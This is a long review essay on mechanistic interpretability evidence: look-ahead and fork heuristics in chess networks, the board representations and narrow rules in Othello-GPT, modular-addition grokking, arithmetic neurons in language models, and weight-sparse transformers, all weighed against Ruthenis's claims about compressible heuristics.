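The support is weaker than it looks. Patching detects only differences between two boards, so a small effect doesn't show that the network doesn't use a square. The knight sacrifice, for example, works only because White's queen keeps the black king from escaping to g8. But the queen stands on the same square in both boards, so patching that square might change very little even if the network uses the queen's position.

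The activations on h4 in layer 10 may also summarise much of the board, because every earlier layer can bring in information from other squares, including the positions of the king, queen and pawns. The experiment shows where the network stores something important about the third move, but not how many facts that information combines.

The search for altered boards came close to the more direct test suggested earlier, changing an irrelevant piece and checking whether the output stays the same. But it discarded changes that left the best move intact, which are the ones that would count as evidence of selectivity.

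### One procedure or many

Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm behind the look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network and followed longer lines, up to the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth move. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on an untrained network.

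Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a "112" puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 matters most for these puzzles. When all three moves land on one square, two other heads matter more. No single head has a strong effect on "122" and "123" puzzles. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't.

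L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves, and it seems to respond to the same pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. For example, two moves to one square followed by a move to another could be moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. If Cruz is right, the network doesn't need a separate rule for each distance.

Cruz also looked at positions where the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. A procedure that compares two lines would produce this result. But Cruz adds that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

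The evidence favours something between one compact procedure and a separate trick for every position. The network seems to reuse parts across many positions, with different parts for different kinds of tactic. A short summary such as "follow the forcing line for a few moves" covers much of the behaviour, but the mechanism is far larger. The rule for how a knight moves takes a line of code, while the 22 knight heads have about 98,000 weights each in their main matrices, or more than two million in total. The number of weights is only an upper limit on how long a description has to be, and these heads probably have other functions too. Still, this fits Ruthenis's expectation that heuristics have messy internals even when their behaviour is simple.

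The mechanism behind the knight fork, the earlier example of a small heuristic, changes with the model's skill setting. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a family of transformers that predict human moves and take the players' ratings as an input, so an experimenter can raise the model's skill without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the score of a knight move that attacked the king and queen at once.

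As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered in the eight-layer network increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by a little over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 layers even for blunders, so part of the change is unrelated to forks. One shallow head contributed about the same amount throughout, while deeper heads became more important.

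Litman also edited the boards so that the same knight move gave check without attacking the queen, or attacked the queen without giving check. The shifts were 0.40 and 0.34, for a total of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the full fork in the same positions. The network may therefore treat a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. A mechanistic description of forks at one rating would be incomplete at another, even though "play the move that attacks both pieces" would apply at both ratings.

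### When later layers override look-ahead

Ruthenis's model of an agent includes something that combines the recommendations of different heuristics. In Leela, the combination sometimes discards the right answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there.

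In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the input alone favoured queen moves. Early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, and only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1117 by layer 11, then reached 2268 over the last three layers. However, the output stage was trained to read only the last layer, so earlier layers may play weakly partly because they hold the information in another form.

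Sandmann and colleagues filtered puzzles in the same way as the original look-ahead study and found 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Of these puzzles, 87.3 percent involved sacrifices, and in 68.3 percent the network switched to a quiet move. Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect, L12H12 carried information back from it, and probes identified it with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

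The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They tested this by shifting its activations in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this at layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had missed, but it failed 129 that it had solved before.

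This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the intervention isn't very specific. With it, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggressive play, so making the network play more aggressively could help even when no earlier layer had found the solution.

The forgotten puzzles matter for compression because someone with a perfect description of the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in all of them. To predict the network's move, they would also need to describe its preference for safety and how it weighs that preference against the look-ahead.

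### Features that belong to squares

Sparse features let researchers examine individual components, and they are easier to interpret in a network organised by squares. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed a newer Leela network using variants of the sparse autoencoder that imitate each layer's computation. They then wrote a short rule for each of a selection of features and measured its precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and its recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

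| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knights | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy pieces that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Queen exchanges | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Skewers against the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Threats of mate in one by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

These rules summarise the behaviour of single components, and they work much better for simple facts about the board than for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to several features splitting one concept, so that each covers only some of the cases. If so, a full description would also have to specify how the features split the concept. They also selected features they could interpret, so the selection can't show how well a typical feature compresses.

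Lin and colleagues used the same tools to help diagnose a mistake. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern around White's pawn on g2. This is a single case, but it resembles the forgotten puzzles.

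Monroe and colleagues found fork and pin features in Maia-3 that were most active on the squares involved. The researchers could not interpret some features from the positions that activated them most until they saw which squares were active. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Editing a model's internal board

Leela receives the board as input. A model that reads only a list of moves has to reconstruct the board, which makes it a better test of whether a network has a world model. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model to predict the next character in records of real games. Karvonen used probes to find a representation of the board in the model's activations, then edited that representation to check that the model used it.

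In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) measured how well such edits work. They trained a 12-layer model on moves from Lichess games and trained probes to identify the piece on each square. A probe's weights give a direction in the activations for each piece on each square, and shifting the activations along these directions changes the model's internal board. If an edit removes a bishop, for instance, the model should stop predicting moves by that bishop.

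Davis and colleagues scored the edits by how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those based on sparse autoencoders. The probes were most accurate in later layers, but edits worked best in earlier ones, so the layer where a fact is easiest to read is not always the best place to change it.

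These experiments support one part of Ruthenis's picture, in which a shared model of the board informs the choice of moves. But legality is a weak test, because a network could use the edited board to choose legal moves and still rely on something else to choose good ones.

### What a chess network can ignore

A network that receives only the current board can be selective only by ignoring parts of it. Most of these networks also receive some history, which gives them a little more to ignore. The original Leela network took the last eight boards as input. When Jenner and colleagues varied the history they supplied, the network's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot for no clear reason. They then trained the network further to work without the history, and it played just as well. The original network was therefore selective most of the time, but it sometimes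 responded to information it didn't need.

History matters more when the task is to predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted these moves substantially better when it was given seven earlier boards, with no significant gain from extending this to 31. They suggest that a player's earlier moves reveal plans and weaknesses. The rules of chess are the same for both networks, but the relevant information depends on whether the aim is to find the best move or the one a person is most likely to play.

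Davis and colleagues report that their model's internal state depends on the board, not on the order of moves that led to it. Karvonen's model also keeps an estimate of the player's skill, which helps it predict the player's next move. Adding a vector representing greater skill to the model's activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

Even skill at chess is a fact about chess, so a network trained only on chess has no other knowledge that could interfere with its moves. It therefore can't show whether a heuristic would pick out the chess-related part of a broader world model. Testing that part of Ruthenis's claim requires a system that also knows about other things, such as a general language model.

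## Small networks trained on tasks with known rules

Nobody knows a short, exact rule for playing chess well. If researchers find a messy mechanism in a chess network, they can't tell whether training missed a compact solution or none exists. Simpler tasks with known short rules remove much of this uncertainty, because experimenters can look inside a trained network and check whether it found the rule. For example, the rule for a legal move in Othello takes one sentence, and so does the method for adding two numbers on a clock.

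How well learned components compress depends on the task. A small network trained to add numbers modulo 113 learned a compact algorithm that researchers could write down and test. A network trained on Othello moves, and several language models doing ordinary arithmetic, relied on large collections of narrow rules.

### The board inside an Othello network

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, one playing black and the other white. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far from the new disc.

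In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on sequences of random legal Othello moves. The network has eight layers and 25 million weights. Given a list of moves, it predicts which moves are legal next. It never receives the board or the rules, yet its top prediction is illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues could read the board accurately from the network's activations, but only with a fairly powerful probe. A probe that used a weighted sum of the activations to classify each square as black, white or empty was wrong more than 20 percent of the time. A small neural network used as a probe had an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, but it may have computed part of the board state itself.

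Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a weighted sum of the activations was 99 percent accurate by layer 4, compared with about 35 percent for an untrained network. The old labels had failed because a black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" each turn, so no single direction in the activations represents black throughout a game.

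To check that the network uses this board, they shifted its activations along the probe's directions to flip a disc, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10.

The result mildly supports human-compatibility, since "mine" and "yours" are ordinary concepts for anyone playing the game. It is also a reason to interpret failed probes carefully. Researchers had looked for a description of the board from a spectator's point of view, and for a while their failure to find one looked like evidence that the network stored the board in a complicated way.

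The network's board representation doesn't explain all of its predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network may use both the board and simpler cues.

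### How researchers found one narrow rule

The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board state by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The network can't update the board after each move for a whole game, as a person can, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

One of these rules has the condition "A4 is played AND B4 is not blank AND C4 is not blank". When the condition holds, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Letters stand for rows here, so the three squares lie directly below A4, which is on the edge. Any discs the move captures there now belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "theirs" to the player who moves next.

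*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces the rule back from a single position. The probe gave no clear reading for C4 after layer 0, but correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. The activations are a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so the researcher could measure how far each part pushed them along the probe's direction for C4. Neuron 421 in layer 1 made a large contribution. Its outgoing weights push the readings for B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine" together, and much of its input came from signals that A4 had just been played.

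This suggested a simpler rule in which playing A4 was enough. The researcher tested it on 50 games and found 13 in which B4 or C4 did not become "theirs". In six of them, one of those squares was still empty, and neuron 421 did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the squares was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. The researcher used this comparison to add the rule's extra conditions, then found how the network checks B4. Three attention heads carry information about whether a player has already used B4, and if not, a neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421.

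The rule's input is highly selective, but the rule is only approximately correct. In seven of the 44 games where the neuron fired, it pushed at least one square the wrong way, and later layers corrected the mistake. The rule also explains only 20 to 25 percent of the original change at C4, because neuron 421 supplied about 37 percent of that change and A4 accounted for about 60 percent of the neuron's activation.

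One worked example can't show how the model computes the whole board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes a broader mechanism, in which attention layers copy each square's colour from earlier moves, and suggests its results may be mild evidence against the many-rules account.

### How much the Othello rules compress

The evidence that the network learned many narrow rules is stronger for the later step, predicting legal moves from the board. The one-sentence rule for a legal move becomes 1,036 patterns when written out for every square, direction and length of line: 336 along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that neurons in layers 4 to 6, each devoted to a single move, detect 75 percent of these patterns with near-perfect precision and recall.

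Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from facts about the board and the latest move. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an r² above 0.7.

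A tree four questions deep contains up to 15 questions, each chosen from 320 possible facts, and 16 possible outputs. At 8 bits per output, the tree takes roughly 250 bits, while the neuron's 512 incoming weights would take 4,096 bits at the same precision. But the tree may miss up to 30 percent of the variance, and by the formula given earlier for chess evaluations, an r² of 0.7 saves less than one bit per exact activation recorded.

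Much of the missing detail seems unimportant for finding legal moves. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, the network's accuracy stayed high. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

They also tested whether the trees had identified the right neurons. For each square, they silenced the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move there legal. Outside the centre of the board, this reduced the move's probability to below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but often incomplete, so the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

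These findings fit Ruthenis's picture fairly well. Individual components depend on a few squares and their behaviour can often be summarised briefly, while a description of the full mechanism is long. The remaining neurons may be harder to describe, or may follow rules with more than four conditions.

It is less clear whether the full mechanism is incompressible. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* compares it to a computer program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops. On parallel hardware, the program would become many local checks, and someone inspecting them might not recognise the short program that generated them. If a short program could generate the network's rules, those rules would have a compact description even though the network stores each one separately.

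The 1,036 patterns are such a list, because one sentence can specify all of them. Rules like the one for A4 are less promising, because the network makes mistakes that the rules of Othello would not produce. A full description of the network would have to include which shortcuts it uses and how later layers correct them.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

General language models are much larger than Othello-GPT, but arithmetic provides an equally clear standard for comparison. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) tested four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on simple problems such as 226 − 68 and used activation patching to find the parts of each model that affect the answer.

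The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 did most of its arithmetic in the second half of the network. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, could reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of them responded to simple numerical patterns. One fired on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain interval. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raised the score of 158 slightly, and together they made it the model's answer.

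Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. A match required an overlap of only 60 percent between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed familiar patterns on neurons that do something else.

Their knockout experiments make this less likely. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because each answer depends on several types of rule.

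The mechanism uses a few thousand rules, which is far more compact than a table of all the roughly 500,000 whole-number addition problems with answers up to 1,000. But it is less compact than the column addition children learn at school, which needs only a small table for single digits and a rule for carrying.

Column addition may have been of little use to the models, because they process each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that models processing digits separately might behave differently. The true compact rule for a task is therefore not always a compact solution for a network, which is limited to its own inputs and layers.

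### A compact algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

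The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number n becomes the angle 2πkn/113. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where αₖ is the weight for frequency k. If c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, so even a slight error could change the result. Different frequencies give high values to different wrong answers, so adding them together makes the right answer stand out.

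This formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores and describes much of the mechanism. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely follow a simple function of one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the functions, accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output significantly increased the network's loss, a measure of prediction error. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the parts that the formula leaves out were slightly harmful.

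The structure also shortens the description of the weights. The matrix that connects neurons to answers has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. The formula approximates it with ten directions of 512 numbers each, or 5,120 numbers, and choosing the five frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 more bits. (Researchers have since used proofs to measure the compactness of such explanations more strictly.)

This network is tidier inside than Ruthenis expects learned heuristics to be. But it had only one task, which has an unusually neat solution in terms of waves, while Ruthenis's argument concerns agents with many heuristics that training has patched together over time.

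### Good predictions without the right world model

Othello-GPT and the modular addition network both represent something that determines the right answer. But a network can also predict well without a consistent world model, and two studies led by Keyon Vafa show that ordinary tests can easily miss the inconsistency.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

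The researchers then applied two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the same directions should be possible afterwards. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. The taxi models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's output, it included streets that don't exist and couldn't be built. The models also became much less reliable when forced to take detours, because a faulty map matters more off the usual route.

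In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what a network carries over to new tasks. In their inductive-bias probe, they train a network further on small sets of examples consistent with a proposed world model, then check whether it extends them to new cases as that world model would suggest.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits with a short formula, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them. But when the researchers trained the network to predict the forces, it did poorly. They searched for a formula that matched its predictions and found one that made no physical sense. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems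 they used.

This is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law as a general tool. The network could still have contained some trace of the law, stored in a form that further training failed to use.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive-bias probe to Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks seemed to group positions by what could happen next. This resembles the weather forecaster in the Gooder Regulator example, who can forget any difference that never changes the advice customers need. Othello-GPT receives every move played so far at each turn, so it can ignore a disc that doesn't affect the current legal moves and work out its color later.

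*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board state could be read from even a one-layer Othello network, but only the deeper networks used it to predict moves. Good prediction, a correct world state and a compact mechanism are therefore separate findings. The taxi models showed only good prediction. Othello-GPT predicts well and has a mostly correct world state, while the modular addition network has all three.

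### The same output from orderly or fractured networks

Even networks that behave exactly alike may work differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw almost the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour.

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the site produced variations on them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first network's final image. They then changed individual weights and watched how the picture changed.

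The Picbreeder networks were often orderly. In a network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the conventionally trained copy distorted the image in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another.

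They suggest that large models may have similar internals, which would make it harder for those models to generalise, be creative and keep learning. But their image networks are tiny and unlike large trained models. A network that copies a single picture never has to handle a new one, so it gains nothing from representing a mouth as a separate part. A large model trained on millions of varied examples may gain much more from reusable parts. The comparison shows that networks with identical output can have different internals, but it can't show how common fractured internals are in large models.

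### When training favours the compact solution

Modular addition provides the clearest evidence about training conditions. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their formula to track how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised examples without using the frequencies it would later rely on. It then gradually built the wave-based algorithm, while its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. From about pass 9,400, it shed the memorised solution, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

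Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights unless they help to reduce errors, seems to have driven this change. The wave-based algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it once both solutions work. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it didn't occur without some form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages complicated solutions. Other researchers have argued that grokking can occur without an explicit constraint, because a side effect of the training method may have the same effect.

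More data helped too. When the network saw enough of the possible pairs, it improved on new pairs at the same time as on the training examples. A memorised solution has to grow with the number of examples, while the wave-based algorithm stays the same size.

The network's design affects which compact solution it learns. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found a few wave frequencies in networks that process their inputs one at a time. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changes to the training settings also led to different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the wave features emerge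 through a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which parts of the network that by chance start with favourable random weights come to dominate during training.

Longer training alone did not produce a compact algorithm for ordinary arithmetic in Pythia, one of the four language models Nikankin and colleagues studied. At step 23,000 of training, Pythia already relied mainly on the narrow rules, and it kept adding to them through step 143,000. A few thousand imperfect rules may have been good enough, since arithmetic was only a small part of what the model had to learn.

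For Othello, the choice of training games affected the world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on random legal games did very well on their consistency tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. Random games include many positions that experts would avoid, so a network can rely less on habits of expert play. But Othello-GPT also learned from random games, and researchers still found many narrow rules inside it. Varied data may therefore be enough for a network to model the board consistently, but not enough for it to learn a compact way to compute the board.

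Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested training a deeper, narrower network on a smaller but more diverse set of games, hoping it would grok a more general algorithm. Others doubted that a much shorter method would fit in a transformer of this shape. Training Othello networks with different depths and amounts of weight decay would help show which group is right.

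## Chess and other skills inside general language models

General language models learn from text on almost every subject, and they can play chess in the middle of a conversation about something else. That makes them a better test of Ruthenis's chess example than networks trained only on chess.

The evidence from these models partly supports him. Researchers have trained language models in which a narrow skill uses a tiny, separable circuit, but skills in ordinary models seem to share components. Claude, an ordinary model in this sense, has something like a common store that many processes read from, though some of its routine skills work without it.

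### How well language models play

Most language models play chess badly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. At every turn, a model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, so it didn't have to remember anything. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, won 45 percent of their games on average. The others won less than 1 percent, and 72 percent of their games ended because the model failed to make a valid choice in the allowed number of attempts. These averages leave out more than ten models that scored nothing.

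OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the study. It won all 30 games against the random opponent at its medium setting. At its low setting, it earned a rating of about 758 against an adjustable chess engine. Kolasani and colleagues place that rating slightly above the average player and far below master level. In *ChessArena*, Liu et al. (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models, and none beat Maia-1100, a network that plays like a human amateur.

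Newer language models play chess better. In Google's public competition, Game Arena, the models playing chess receive only text, with no tools and no check on whether a move is legal, according to the news site Chessdom. Google reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings and had improved significantly on the previous generation. Their written reasoning referred to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A language model can learn these concepts from chess books, so they are much weaker evidence for natural abstractions than the concepts found in AlphaZero.

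Weak play doesn't count against Ruthenis's claim, since a bad heuristic can still have a narrow input. It matters more whether these models have an internal representation of the board that a heuristic could use as input.

### Illegal moves and missing world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thinks they don't form a robust model of chess. His *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) points out that ChatGPT can correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight and then make that move in a game. In another game, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from check. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whose blog Marcus quotes, reports forcing o3 into illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus thinks the models get through the opening by repeating common sequences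 and get lost once the position is unfamiliar.

However, illegal moves can have other causes. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a reply as illegal if it breaks the rules of chess or if the researchers can't extract a valid move from it. The share of badly written moves alone ranged from 0.07 percent for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 14.4 percent for Claude Opus. A 2025 version of *ChessArena* separates the two kinds of failure and also tests models that receive a list of legal moves.

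| Model | List of legal moves | Unreadable replies | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained further on chess | No | 0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained further on chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The Qwen model fits Marcus's description well. Nearly a third of its moves were illegal when it wasn't given the list of legal moves, which a player with a reliable internal board and a grasp of the rules wouldn't need. Most of o3's failures, by contrast, were unreadable replies, and only about 3 percent of its readable moves were illegal.

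At an error rate of 3 percent per move, about 70 percent of 40-move games would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Acher's experience is therefore compatible with a model that can usually distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. Such a model probably has a partial and unreliable representation of the board, like the taxi models whose implied map of Manhattan included streets that don't exist.

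Karvonen's chess network learned to represent both the board and the player's skill by predicting the next character. This challenges Marcus's view that the Othello network is the only solid case of a language-model-like system that maintains a full world model. But Karvonen's network was small and trained only on chess, so it doesn't show how accurately a general language model represents the board.

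### Cutting one skill out of a model

If chess skill had its own components, someone could extract them from a general model and discard the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with a different skill, predicting Python code. They estimated how much removing each neuron from Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, would change the model's error on Python, then removed the neurons that seemed to matter least.

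When Michaud and colleagues removed even a small share of the neurons that seemed unimportant, the error rose quickly, but a little further training on Python restored the model's performance. After a moderate amount of further training, models that had lost random neurons predicted Python just as accurately as models that had lost the seemingly unimportant ones. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their method can identify.

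This is moderate evidence against local skills. The further training may have rebuilt the skill in whichever neurons remained, in which case the final scores are weak evidence of where it was before. A skill could also be spread over every neuron and still be separate, if it used its own directions in the activations or its own combinations of weights. Researchers look for such combinations of weights with a method called parameter decomposition. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the pruned language models had lost outside Python, so the experiment can't show whether their other skills survived.

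They did measure this in small networks trained on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. The researchers trained each network on two families of puzzles, then pruned it to keep only its ability to solve one. They could often recover some performance on the other family, which suggests that the two shared neurons. How much they shared depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. When the researchers trained a network further before pruning, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, they could remove the unwanted ability completely.

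The puzzle results also suggest one reason skills overlap. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four simple puzzles plus a harder one that combined them, 27 learned the harder one. When they trained 40 networks on the harder puzzle alone, none learned it, even after two billion examples. The successful networks had apparently reused parts they learned from the simple puzzles. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and AlphaZero shows that chess doesn't need broad training. But a language model that learns chess alongside many other skills may still build its chess skill from parts that also serve other purposes.

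Michaud and colleagues suggest that extracting narrow systems should be possible if general ability is a large collection of task-specific circuits, but may be hard if that ability comes from a single unified algorithm. Ruthenis's agent has both specialised heuristics and a general planner, so only the heuristics would be easy to cut out.

### Training a model to keep skills separate

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training process so that skills would be easier to separate. They forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest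 set of parts that could still perform it with every other part fixed at its average activation.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One circuit closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the quoted text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them.

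Another circuit determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the model fails on long lists. Similarly capable ordinary models failed in the same way. A short description of the mechanism was therefore enough to predict an error that nobody had noticed from the model's behaviour.

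Each of these circuits has a selective input, a short behavioural summary and a short mechanistic description. The circuits are tidier than Ruthenis expects heuristics to be, but this doesn't contradict him. He argues that ordinary training puts no pressure on heuristics to be tidy, and Gao and colleagues had to add that pressure themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

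For a given total size, making the weights sparser made the model easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Choosing between two quotation marks is also far simpler than choosing a chess move.

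### Edits that stay in one place

Ruthenis expects heuristics to be specialised but to draw on a shared store of knowledge. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he gives an example of evidence against a shared store, which comes from ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model's weights. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes about the tower as if it were there, but doesn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. Similarly, editing a fact about cheese doesn't change what the model writes about particular kinds of cheese.

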